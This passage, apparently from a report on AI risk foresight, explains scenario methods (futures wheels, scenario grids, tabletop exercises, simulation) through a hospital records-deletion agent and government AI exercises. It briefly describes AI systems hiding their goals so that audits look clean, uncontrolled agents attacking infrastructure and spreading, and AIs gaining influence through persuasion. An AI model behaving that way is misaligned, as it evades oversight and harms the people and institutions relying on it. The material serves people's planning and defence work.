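Two studies from 2026 tested language models in this role. Fröhling and colleagues had six copies of GPT-4.1 mini fill in futures wheels for four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that answers children's questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. Each copy worked alone with an assigned attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the third-round consequences were negative.

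The researchers ran the procedure 30 times for each product. Runs produced an average of 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. Another step removed benefits and duplicates, leaving 27 risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

For comparison, the study's 84 experts and laypeople each filled in the same kind of wheel individually, 36 of them with the option of AI help. Experts working unaided listed 7 to 17 risks per product, while those who could ask for AI help listed 23 to 32. But the number of items listed is a poor measure of foresight. In a separate test, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run and GPT-4.1 mini about 81, which doesn't show that GPT-5 foresaw 50% more.

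Experts also rated the models' risks as more novel, but the people's risks as more likely and more severe. However, 170 experts rated the first set and a different 120 rated the second, so some of the difference may come from the raters. Seven senior specialists saw both sets. They found the models' lists broad, and some welcomed having a list to start from, but they set aside risks that would apply to any AI product, such as data breaches. They also added 19 risks that the models had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out.

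The models' ideas were also fairly similar. New risks became rare after about 20 runs. Depending on the product, between 42 and 78 per cent of the risks were social. None were environmental, although the specialists quickly raised discarded toys as one such risk. Even with duplicates removed, four of the 21 risks listed for the chatbot involved a heavier load on healthcare systems. The researchers warn that language models tend to recombine familiar worries, so a long list can wrongly suggest that little is missing.

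Govers and colleagues studied teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce those risks. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion and four discussed a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams had an AI tool that gave hints on request, grouped ideas and looked up real incidents.

| | Risks, with AI | Risks, without AI | All ideas, with AI | All ideas, without AI |
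|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 96 | 80 | 242 | 163 |
| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 | 138 | 98 |

The paper gives the overall gain in the kidney case as 22 per cent, but its counts work out to 41 per cent. More important for tracing failures, the number of risks grew much less than the total number of ideas, by 20 per cent for the chatbot and about 10 per cent in the kidney case, where most of the extra ideas were ways to reduce risks. Outside experts rated the chatbot risks from teams with AI as more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. They rated the kidney risks from teams with AI as more specific to the product, but otherwise about the same. The chatbot comparison had three teams on each side and the kidney comparison had two, so one unusually good team could account for much of any difference.

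The two studies disagree about whether people or AI models identify broader risks. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model itself could do. Fröhling and colleagues found the reverse. The instructions given to the models may explain much of the difference. Fröhling and colleagues told their models to describe effects on society, and also filtered the models' lists. The workshop tool used by Govers and colleagues was meant to help developers find specific problems they could fix, and it relied on an existing list of AI risks. A supplier that wants both societal and model-specific risks will probably have to ask for each separately. Neither study could check whether any of the predicted harms would occur.

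Chatbot teams with the AI tool also felt less anxious about the product, more confident in assessing its risks, and more willing to recommend it. These changes may be justified if the teams had found good safeguards. They could also be a drawback, because the product was no safer after the workshop than before, and people who feel reassured may stop looking for risks.

Timing clearly affected how people received the help. Participants called an early version of the tool, which offered ideas every five to seven minutes, intrusive and patronising. With the later version, teams mostly turned to the AI when they were stuck or short of time, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

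The supplier's staff could therefore finish their own wheel before asking a model to extend it, and leave at least half an hour to review the additions with the pharmacist and the clerk. They should also avoid using the model that runs the records agent. A model that cannot tell twins apart when it deletes files may also fail to mention twins when someone asks it what could go wrong.

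## Choosing a set of scenarios that differ

A premortem or an event tree starts from one failure. If the supplier always starts from the Friday update that deletes records overnight, it will prepare well for that failure, with a technician on call, a switch to freeze deletions and a clean backup from Thursday. These preparations would do little if the agent deleted a few records a day for half a year, because they rely on the failure being easy to see. The supplier can't discover this weakness by going through the Friday scenario again.

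More scenarios help only if they call for different preparations. Moving an update from Friday to Sunday, for example, changes the story but not the preparations it calls for. A single storyline makes more sense for a work like *AI 2027*, whose stated goal is predictive accuracy.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

Workshops usually build their scenarios from the two drivers they consider most uncertain, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) note in *Polyscene*. Planners give each driver two contrasting outcomes and draw the four combinations as a grid. The supplier might choose how long a failure lasts and how many hospitals it reaches:

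| | One hospital | All 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | A wrong setting deletes files overnight | A bad update deletes files everywhere overnight |
| Months | One hospital's agent follows an outdated retention rule | The shared model misjudges a few files a day everywhere |

The two uncertainties have to be able to vary independently. The number of hospitals affected and the number of records deleted would mostly rise together, so a grid with those two axes would have two nearly empty corners.

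A team can draw a grid in an afternoon and remember it easily, but it covers only the two chosen uncertainties. Shell's managers learned little from the early French scenarios, which formed a grid of this kind. The supplier's grid doesn't show whether anyone can recover the records, so its bottom right corner could be a nuisance or a permanent loss at every hospital.

### Eight cases for the records agent

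Morphological analysis, in the form that Tom Ritchey described in 2006, can handle more dimensions. Planners list the dimensions and the values each can take, write out every combination, and strike out those that contradict themselves. They then choose a few of the remaining combinations to develop into scenarios. With three dimensions of two values each, the supplier gets eight cases:

| Case | Duration | Hospitals | Recoverable? | What happens |
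|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hours | one | yes | A hospital loads the wrong retention rule, notices by noon and restores last night's backup |
| 2 | hours | one | no | The agent deletes letters that a hospital scanned that morning and has already shredded |
| 3 | hours | all | yes | An update deletes twins' files everywhere overnight, and the supplier restores them the next day |
| 4 | hours | all | no | The same update also deletes the backups, which the agent has permission to tidy |
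| 5 | months | one | yes | One hospital's agent deletes X-ray reports, but the X-ray department has its own copies |
| 6 | months | one | no | One hospital's agent deletes maternity notes too early, and the last good backup expires before a patient asks for hers |
| 7 | months | all | yes | The agent deletes test results everywhere, but the laboratories can send them again |
| 8 | months | all | no | The agent deletes a few allergy notes a day everywhere, and nobody notices until the backups no longer contain the first ones |

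Managers can easily cross out cases that seem unlikely but aren't contradictory. One might cross out case 4 because the supplier makes a backup every night, but the case describes how those backups could fail. Another might cross out case 7 because the supplier keeps backups for only 30 days, forgetting the laboratories' copies. Neither case is contradictory, so all eight stay.

Suppose the agents at different hospitals exchange no notes, and the supplier adds a fourth dimension for whether the fault lies in one hospital's settings or in the shared model. There are now 16 combinations, and four of them contradict themselves, because a wrong setting at one hospital can't delete records at the other 199.

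If the supplier has time for only four of the eight cases, it could use 2, 3, 5 and 8. Any two of these differ in two of the three dimensions, and together they include every pairing of duration with reach, duration with recovery, and reach with recovery. Cases 1, 4, 6 and 7 also do this, but they omit the slow, permanent loss at every hospital. Capability-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues recommend to governments, samples scenarios in much the same way.

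### The loss that outlasts the backups

Case 8 is the kind of slow harm that, as Lempert and colleagues warned, scenarios tend to leave out.

Suppose the agent deletes 300 files a day at each hospital, three of them wrongly, and the supplier keeps backups for 30 days. After 180 days, the agent has wrongly deleted 108,000 records across the 200 hospitals. The 18,000 deleted in the last 30 days are still in the backups, but the other 90,000 are permanently lost. The earlier one-day failure permanently lost 2,880 of the 288,000 records it deleted. The slow failure therefore permanently loses about 31 times as many records, even though it deletes fewer than half as many.

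The supplier's other preparations don't help either. An error rate of 1 per cent will not trigger the automatic freeze. A nurse who can't find a letter will probably assume that a colleague misfiled it. Each hospital may receive a few complaints about missing letters, but nobody compares them between hospitals.

Sampling deletions works better. A clerk at one hospital who checks ten random deletions a day has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a wrong one within 30 days, which is about when the first lost records drop out of the backups. If every hospital checked one deletion a day and reported the result to the supplier, they would have an 87 per cent chance of finding an error on the first day. These figures assume that the clerks can still see the deleted file and would recognise the mistake. The supplier could also keep one backup a month for two years, which would preserve most records that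 were at least a month old when the agent deleted them.

### The British scenarios of 2024 and 2026

Governments use the same method for much larger questions. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dated January 2024, grew out of work for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Two extremes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, discarded incoherent combinations, and shortlisted 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

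The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June with help from the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, updates the set. It separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 combinations of scores, from which the office developed five scenarios:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
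|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems well beyond those of 2026. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

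The records agent's failure would look different in each of these worlds. In Slow Burn, agents still surprise their operators by deleting documents, but organisations give them little autonomy. Augmented Growth is the most optimistic of the five, with a booming economy and shared safety standards, but many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails, so a hospital might have nobody who could take over from the agent. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals, incidents appear isolated and fixes appear to work, so a clean audit of the agent's deletions would prove much less.

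Augmented Growth also fills a gap, because the earlier set had no largely favourable scenario and none of its five futures scored above 3 for cooperation. The office had left such futures out on purpose. It wanted challenging worlds without new UK policies for officials to test their ideas against, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action.

But the new scenario replaced one called Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. The office moved its theme of unpredictable systems into Take-Off, where access is restricted and adoption is high. The 2026 set therefore has no future in which extremely capable AI is freely available, and none in which it exists but few organisations use it. The scales have changed too much for an exact comparison between the old and new sets, but an official who worked only from the new one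 could miss both possibilities.

The office suggests that officials test a policy in all five futures, see how an unexpected shock would affect it, or choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there (backcasting). It reports that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios, which is evidence of demand but doesn't establish that any policy improved.

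### Who develops advanced AI, and how fast

Scenarios about the most advanced AI often depend on whether one actor or many will control it. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios by that question and by whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or leaves it gradual. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

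Plateau has two endings, which depend on the result of one company's enormous training run in 2027. If the result disappoints, investors leave and people get used to AI that is cheap and useful but limited. If it succeeds, a competitor soon publishes a model that is about as good, outsiders strip away its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, transport firms and local governments. Events are the same in both endings until mid-2027, so a planner can see which event separates them.

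The two axes are mainly a guide for readers. To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change important decisions. It cut them to nine by removing those that were mostly causes or consequences of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations. The researchers looked for pairs and triples of values that didn't belong together, so that they wouldn't have to read every combination. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, and the four rules they give as examples would leave 210.

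They then grouped what remained into about ten narratives and sent drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, leaving out people with direct ties to industry. The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. Some comments changed the set of scenarios. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but experts described a long standoff instead, so the researchers wrote both endings. They assigned no likelihoods, because they wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it.

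One of their rules excludes a logically possible future as well as contradictory ones. Without an international agreement, it rules out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If these conditions are read literally, both would be true if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else. The centre excluded that case based on how the industry looked at the time, which is a judgement about likelihood.

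RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, explores eight scenarios about the effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the world order. AGI means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. RAND's summary, carried by geopolitic.ro (2025), describes three of the scenarios. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. The failure in this last scenario creates the new world order, whereas most scenario sets start with a world and then consider failures within it. A supplier could apply this approach by asking what governments would do to every records agent after one had caused a disaster.

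### How a set can mislead

Planners tend to write scenarios about the threat that most recently frightened them. Of the 15 scenarios that the United States adopted for national emergency planning after the attacks of September 2001, 12 were about terrorism. If an agency rated each purchase by the number of scenarios in which it would help, equipment for terrorist attacks could score 12 and equipment for hurricanes 1, even if hurricanes were far more common.

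Leaving out good outcomes also distorts the test. The Centre for Future Generations excluded futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This kept the set manageable, but if every future with such models also includes a disaster, banning them will tend to look sensible, and nobody will see what the ban would sacrifice where little goes wrong. Similarly, the supplier won't learn how much trouble an over-sensitive freeze causes unless it includes a year in which its agent works well.

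A set with a bad, a middling and a good case can lead people to treat the middle one as the forecast. If the supplier's three scenarios involve losing ten, 1,000 and 100,000 records, managers will probably budget for 1,000, although nobody has said that this loss is the most likely. The British set of 2026 has some of this risk because it groups its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The office reduced the risk by putting two very different scenarios in the middle group. They have the same capability score, but one scores 5 for cooperation and the other 1, so an official who plans for "continued progress" still has to ask which of them to expect.

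The hardest problem to see is an assumption that every scenario shares. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios assume more capable AI generally leads to wider adoption, and says that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. The eight cases for the records agent all assume that the supplier is there to respond. If the supplier went bankrupt during the failure, there might be no technician to freeze the deletions and nobody to pay for the storage that holds the backups. The eight cases also assume that the agent deletes records. If it wrote wrong allergies into them instead, the supplier would not find the errors by counting deletions. The supplier could look for shared assumptions by listing what stays the same in every case and asking someone outside the company which items might change.

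### Searching for different futures by computer

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi propose searching specifically for scenarios that differ from one another. They argue that workshops produce only three to five narratives, may favour familiar futures, and take too much work to repeat whenever conditions change. To model the subject for their program, Polyscene, an analyst lists the actors and what each wants, the events that can occur, the conditions each event requires and the changes it makes. The analyst also names the drivers, which are the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another, and sets a maximum number of events. The program returns one story for each combination of driver values it can reach.

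In each story, actors must also have a reason for what they do, events must connect, something the organisation cares about must change, and the ending must differ from what the organisation expects. In a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, the drivers are whether the oil producers stay united and whether the Middle East is at war. The program finds two futures within three events. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers split and economic growth continues. The program rejects a story in which the producers split while their embargo is still in force, because the analyst has specified that an embargo requires unity.

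A larger test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from their relations on 1 January 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs was at war, which allows 32,768 combinations. With at most five events, Polyscene found eight of these combinations. Five pairs went to war in at least one of the eight, including all three pairs that exchanged strikes in the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The three real conflicts overlapped, but the set includes only one of the three overlaps, between Iran's conflicts with Israel and the United States.

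Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the time. But the program started with only seven pairs marked as hostile or tense, and a plain list of those seven would also have included all three. The researchers built the model after the wars had begun, and they don't present the comparison as a standalone test. A correct ending also doesn't guarantee a useful story. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia.

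The second test covered how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer that depends on it. It had three yes-or-no drivers: whether the route is closed, whether ships have diverted, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. For the Suez Canal, Polyscene found three outcomes: closure, diversion, or both. These match the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. The researchers don't count the blockage as a success, because they had used it to set the program's thresholds.

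The set included no factory stoppages, but in January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts and materials arrived late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. The researchers suggest that a higher limit could produce such a stop, but their runs with up to seven events found the same number of outcomes.

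Limiting the number of events favours short scenarios, so a program like this could easily miss the records agent's case 8, where the harm comes from thousands of small deletions. The supplier could write "a month of unnoticed losses" into the model as a single event, but would have to think of it first, because Polyscene can only use events it has been given.

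## Playing scenarios out in exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads a group through a scenario while the participants take roles and decide what to do through discussion, without touching a real system. Unlike a program such as Polyscene, the participants can respond in ways the scenario's author never considered, or discover that they can't respond at all.

### How an exercise runs

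Suppose the supplier of the records agent holds a two-hour exercise. The technician on call, the weekend help-desk contractor and the manager who can authorise a shutdown play themselves. A pharmacist, a nurse and an IT manager from one of the hospitals do the same. A facilitator runs the session and a colleague takes notes.

The facilitator begins by reading out the opening situation. It is 7:40 on a Saturday morning, and the pharmacist has found three blank allergy fields. Only the facilitator knows that an update went wrong overnight at all 200 hospitals. In the first turn, the participants say what they would do and in what order, and the facilitator rules on what happens as a result. If the technician says she would freeze deletions, the facilitator might rule that this takes half an hour, or ask who gave her permission. The facilitator needs facts for these rulings, such as how long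 the last test of the freeze took, because otherwise the group learns only what the facilitator believes.

The second turn jumps to noon, when sixty hospitals have reported missing notes and a journalist has called. The participants revise their decisions, then drop their roles to discuss where they got stuck. The supplier assigns each problem to a named person with a deadline for fixing it.

This kind of exercise can't measure response time. A group may spend 20 minutes arguing over a decision that would take one minute in a real incident, or cover an all-night repair in a single sentence. The supplier has to run a live drill to find out how long a freeze takes.

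### What a written scenario leaves out

Someone writing a scenario can simply state that the supplier restores the records, but in an exercise a participant has to order the restoration, and the others can object.

The participants may find that nobody has the authority to act, or that everybody thinks someone else has it. For example, the technician might wait for the manager to order the freeze, while the manager assumes she has already started it. They may also lack information they need. The contractor might want to warn the other 199 hospitals, but their weekend phone numbers are on an office computer that he can't access from home.

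Two sensible plans can also conflict. The supplier intends to restore Friday's backup at 2 p.m., while the hospitals have told nurses to ask every patient about allergies and type in the answers. If nurses at each of the 200 hospitals enter 40 notes before then, the restoration will erase all 8,000. Neither the supplier nor the hospitals could have spotted this from their own plan.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

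RAND uses a similar format for national governments. Its centre for the geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format and four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare. In these four runs, they played the department heads who advise the American president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In each of two turns, an expert briefs the group, which asks questions, discusses its options and recommends a course of action to the president. At the end, the participants look back at their first decisions. Some groups also consider what the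 government could have done beforehand.

Robot Insurgency opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the group learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

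The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | treat the attack as an act of war and forestall further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | enemy |
| Terrorists | build a broad international coalition | desirable member |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | close partner |

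The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for deep cooperation. Participants therefore wanted a way to find out quickly who or what was behind an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whatever the answer, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control. For the supplier, the freeze on deletions is a step of this kind.

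Participants wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model at short notice, but they weren't sure how it could do this, since most of the experts work for AI companies. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan, written in advance, for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. All four groups tried to shut machines down but doubted that the government could do it. The government would need help from many companies, some of them abroad. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an attacker might control the software.

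The groups unsurprisingly wanted to know who the attacker was, since Smith and colleagues left the attacker's identity out of the first turn and invited participants to discuss it. The groups' incompatible responses to the possible answers are more informative, because the designers hadn't written the incompatibility into the opening.

The runs also show that a single group can miss a serious problem with its own plan. In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that required close coordination with companies and other countries. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed for that coordination.

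### The same format with other crises

RAND has used the format for very different emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario about a race to build AGI. A later *Infinite Potential* report in the same series (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

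| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What participants lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | uncontrolled AI agents attack vehicles, robots and infrastructure | a quick way to identify the attacker |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to make similar weapons | early warning of biological threats |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have reached it | a way to check claims about what AI can do |
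| European exercises | 3 | criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then an equally capable model appears that anyone can download | agreed thresholds for a crisis, and an independent view of the model's risks |

In all four scenarios, officials struggled to establish what they were dealing with. More facts would not always have settled their disagreements. Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Participants in Viral Uplift also disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. An exercise can reveal such a disagreement before a crisis, but two hours of discussion are unlikely to resolve it.

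The European officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. The state had publicly funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. In the second turn, officials lost most of their leverage, because restricting one company does little once people can download an equivalent model. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use funding and purchasing contracts to obtain more information from developers in advance. The hospitals could similarly require the supplier, in its contract, to share the agent's deletion logs.

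### Intelligence Rising

In RAND's format, the second turn is written in advance and stays the same whatever participants decide in the first. This makes groups easier to compare, but the exercise can't show where a decision would lead. In Intelligence Rising, a longer game about competition to develop advanced AI, players' decisions change what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

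Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two actions of any kind, from passing a law to blockading a port, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and may keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using dice and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

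Some behaviour recurred across games. Teams stole one another's AI secrets. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. When one side was about to win, the other often attacked to stop it. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, but when the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, usually at least one said it would not.

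No team delayed radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the risks and facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. This could show how strongly a race affects people's judgement, but the game's design may also have contributed. The game has conditions for winning, and teams often reached this technology on the final turn, when they had little to gain by waiting. A real company that waited could still release its system the following year.

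The evidence for these patterns is weaker than 43 games might suggest. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, then listed their answers to three questions about what they had learned. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave them their old forms as a reminder and led a session in which they grouped their answers. Much of the result therefore comes from memory. The facilitators had also compared notes throughout, so their agreement is not based on independent observations, as the paper acknowledges.

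Some of the lessons are close to the rules of the game, so the games are poor evidence for them, though they may all be true of the real world. The designers made companies outpace governments unless governments act early, and the facilitators found that governments are slow. The rules include an American presidential election every two turns, and the facilitators found that elections distract the United States. Facilitators also required American attempts to nationalise a company to pass extra checks, and found that nationalisation is easier in China.

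Players also portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. Of the 43 games, 35 took place in person in Britain, the United States, Belgium, Sweden, France or Singapore, and eight were fully remote. None took place in person in China, so the finding mainly describes how people interested in AI risk, most of them in Western countries, imagine the Chinese government. Dice usually helped decide the ending, so a count of good and bad endings would partly reflect the odds set by the rules.

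### When one government is unusually competent

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which one person plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes benign, harmful and mixed ones. Others play governments, AI companies and safety researchers.

One participant has described two games with different assumptions about which government was competent. In the first, the American government was more capable and more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and the AIs won easily.

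The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could probably still win the race, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. The American government and the leading company weren't worried about losing control of AI, so China had little to offer them. China couldn't even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

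This comparison suggests asking which government could make a pause happen, as well as whether a government would want one. But it rests on one game under each assumption. The second game began only about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which left China little time. One organiser thought China could have bargained more aggressively and wanted to try again, and a bolder player in that role might have changed the outcome.

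The AIs also gained much of their influence through persuasion, because everyone important had come to rely on AI advisers. The participant wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive, and the AIs' success depended partly on how persuasive the people running the game allowed them to be. Some exercises now give language models a role too. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one in which an AI agent played the Chinese government against members of Congress.

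### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold exercises too, but little is public about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report of 9 October, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe involving AI. They expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

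OpenAI confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson said that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and that it does not treat them as inevitable. The spokesperson did not mention a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. The most alarming claim, that many people in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months, comes from unnamed insiders. They may know about dangers that the public doesn't, but without their names or reasons, outsiders can't judge how credible the claim is.

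In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. One bipartisan proposal would require a kill switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system, much as RAND's participants doubted that the government could shut down machines. Preparing for the politics of a disaster is different from practising how to contain it. If the supplier rehearsed only its press statement, it could do well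 in the exercise and still have nobody able to freeze deletions on a Saturday.

### How much the results can prove

The groups in these exercises are small and not randomly chosen. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts playing some of the most senior officials in the country. RAND found its government participants partly through their work on AI and partly through recommendations. People with less interest in AI might have blamed a foreign state without considering an AI agent. Participants also know that nobody will die if they choose badly, so they may take risks that real officials would avoid.

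Four runs are also too few to show how common a reaction is. All four groups wanted to cooperate with China against the uncontrolled agents. Even if RAND had chosen the groups at random, a view held by only 47 per cent of all possible groups would appear in all four about one time in 20. The ten runs of Viral Uplift provide better evidence, but a view held by 74 per cent of groups would also appear in all ten about one time in 20. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, so later groups did not face exactly the same problem as earlier ones.

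Nobody has systematically compared participants' decisions with what officials do in a real emergency of this kind. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a partial comparison with Robot Insurgency. Identifying the agents took nine days, compared with a week in RAND's scenario. OpenAI, the agents' developer, identified them, which supports the participants' view that a government would need the companies' help. But the real agents killed no one and did not bring the United States close to war, so the intrusion did not test the choices that divided the groups.

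RAND's designers claim less for their exercises than these objections might imply. Smith and colleagues use the exercises to find out which questions officials need to answer, which capabilities they lack and which plans they should write in advance. None of this involves estimating how likely an attack is. The researchers argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are connected, and they describe their list of capabilities as incomplete.

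This defence works well when participants find a gap that someone can check afterwards. If one contractor can't reach the hospitals' phone numbers from home, the supplier can confirm the problem on Monday and fix it, even though the group was small and the facilitator made up the blank allergy fields. The defence is weaker when designers use an exercise to rank needs or draw conclusions about the world. Shenk and colleagues' participants called early warning their highest priority, but they did so after a scenario about a pandemic. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more worried about a war over AI, and they may be right to worry, but they had spent four years watching a game they had designed.

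Repeating an exercise with one deliberate change can provide stronger evidence. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND plans to let some groups identify the attacker quickly. If those groups still can't agree on a response, slow identification was not the only obstacle. The supplier could repeat its Saturday exercise with new participants and give the technician standing permission to freeze deletions. If the technician still calls the manager first, lack of practice may be a bigger problem than lack of permission.

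## Simulating many futures by computer

People in an exercise need a couple of hours to play out one scenario. A computer can simulate the records agent's failure 10,000 times in a few seconds, so the supplier can examine far more combinations of circumstances than people could act out. However, the simulation can only use responses that somebody has written into the program.

### Ten thousand runs instead of one

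Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, describes exploratory modelling as the use of computational experiments to reason about systems with significant uncertainty. For the records agent, the supplier would take these steps:

1. It writes a model. Here the number of affected hospitals doubles at a steady rate until the supplier contains the fault or the fault has reached all 200.
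2. It sets a range for each uncertain input. The doubling time could be anything from 15 minutes to six hours, and the response time anything from one hour to 24.
3. It runs the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a new pair of values at random from the two ranges.
4. It marks the runs with a bad outcome, which here means that the fault reaches all 200 hospitals.
5. It looks for conditions that the bad runs share.

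The fault reaches all 200 hospitals in about 24 per cent of the 10,000 runs, and those runs alone bring the average to at least 48 hospitals. A planner who wanted a single estimate would probably take the middle of each range, a doubling time of just over three hours and a response time of 12.5 hours. That allows exactly four doublings, so the estimate would be 16 hospitals, and the supplier might hire enough technicians to repair 16. Half of the runs end with more than 16 hospitals affected.

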